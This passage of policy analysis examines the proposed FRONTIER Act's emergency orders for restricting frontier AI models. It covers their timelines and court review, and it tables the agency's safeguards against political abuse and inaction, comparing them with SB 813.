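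Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government must be able to block a model first and argue about it afterward. His reason is that an AI developer could lose control of a model permanently, whereas workplace accidents do limited damage. Even under workplace law, he notes, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer knows about the case. He takes the danger of abuse seriously, especially through threats, but thinks a formal power with quick court review would be safer than the improvised pressure the government already uses.

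A wrongful order might make a developer lose some weeks of sales, which is serious but recoverable, while wrongly delaying an order might allow a catastrophe. That favors acting first, provided the order expires soon and someone outside the department can overturn it.

The FRONTIER Act meets the first condition better than the second. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce issues a provisional order on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The order lapses by April 15 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making new findings. The Secretary also cannot issue another provisional order on essentially the same facts. But until there is a final order, courts can review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds,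 and the official who issued it also decides the developer's challenge. Letting a judge review the evidence within two weeks, while the order stayed in force, would give the developer more protection without delaying the response.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. This would not have stopped the Pentagon, which relied on a different ground. It also would not stop an official from privately threatening an order to get a concession, since the written findings, the hearing and the notice to Congress are required only when there is an order. Congress could partly address this by requiring Commerce to report any informal request to delay or change a model.

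### Safeguards on the agency

The table lists the main safeguards and how far the FRONTIER Act provides them.

| Safeguard | Failure it mainly addresses | What the FRONTIER Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds and written findings | Political use | Required findings for licenses and revocations; written findings for final emergency orders |
| Expert panels | Both | Procedures for panels to advise on licenses; the advice is not binding |
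| Court review | Mainly political use | A special procedure for emergency orders; ordinary federal law for licensing |
| Reports to Congress | Both | Yearly GAO report on the market for verifiers; notice of each emergency order within three days |
| State attorneys general | Weakness | May opt in to receive reports, and may sue developers |
| Publication | Both | Redacted assessment reports and final emergency orders; no duty to publish licensing decisions |
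| Whistleblower channels | Both | Confidential reporting of safety incidents; no protection from retaliation |

Written grounds make abuse harder because an official has to give a reason that a court can test against the evidence, but they do little about an agency that never acts. Courts seldom review a decision not to enforce a law, though they can order an agency to meet a deadline set by Congress. A would-be verifier still waiting for licensing rules after 180 days might therefore have a case, while a member of the public who thinks an existing verifier is too lenient probably would not.

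Expert panels can give a small office skills it lacks, and their advice makes a political decision easier to spot, but their value depends on who picks the members. Congress appoints two-thirds of the accreditation committee's members, which may be why the committee deadlocked over the law schools instead of endorsing the staff's recommendation. The FRONTIER Act requires only that the Under Secretary set procedures for forming panels by regulation. An Under Secretary could therefore fill the panels with allies or perhaps never convene one. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Under Secretary before an emergency order but may ignore the advice.

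The GAO's first report would be due a year after the bill became law and would at least show whether the office had licensed anyone. Congress could also have the GAO review the office's own work, including any favoritism toward particular verifiers.

State attorneys general are harder for one administration to control because they come from both parties and answer to different voters. They could sue a developer that refused to hire a verifier even if the federal government did nothing. But a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause the state's, so a slow federal case could delay a stronger state case. The states also have no power over a verifier's license.

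Outsiders would see only part of the evidence, because developers redact the published reports themselves and the bill exempts Commerce's copies from freedom-of-information requests. State attorneys general can challenge a redaction, but the Under Secretary decides the challenge. Publishing each decision to grant, refuse or revoke a license, with reasons, would reveal little sensitive information and make favoritism easier to spot.

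The Under Secretary must review incident reports from developers but doesn't have to review those from the public, so an overstretched office could ignore important warnings. Unlike a verifier's employees, the office's staff would have some legal protection if they reported wrongdoing to the department's inspector general.

SB 813 has fewer of these safeguards, though its agency also has less power to abuse. The working groups' findings and the verifiers' yearly reports go to the legislature, so legislators could notice, without being told by the agency, if it designated no verifiers or if the verifiers' reports became uninformative.
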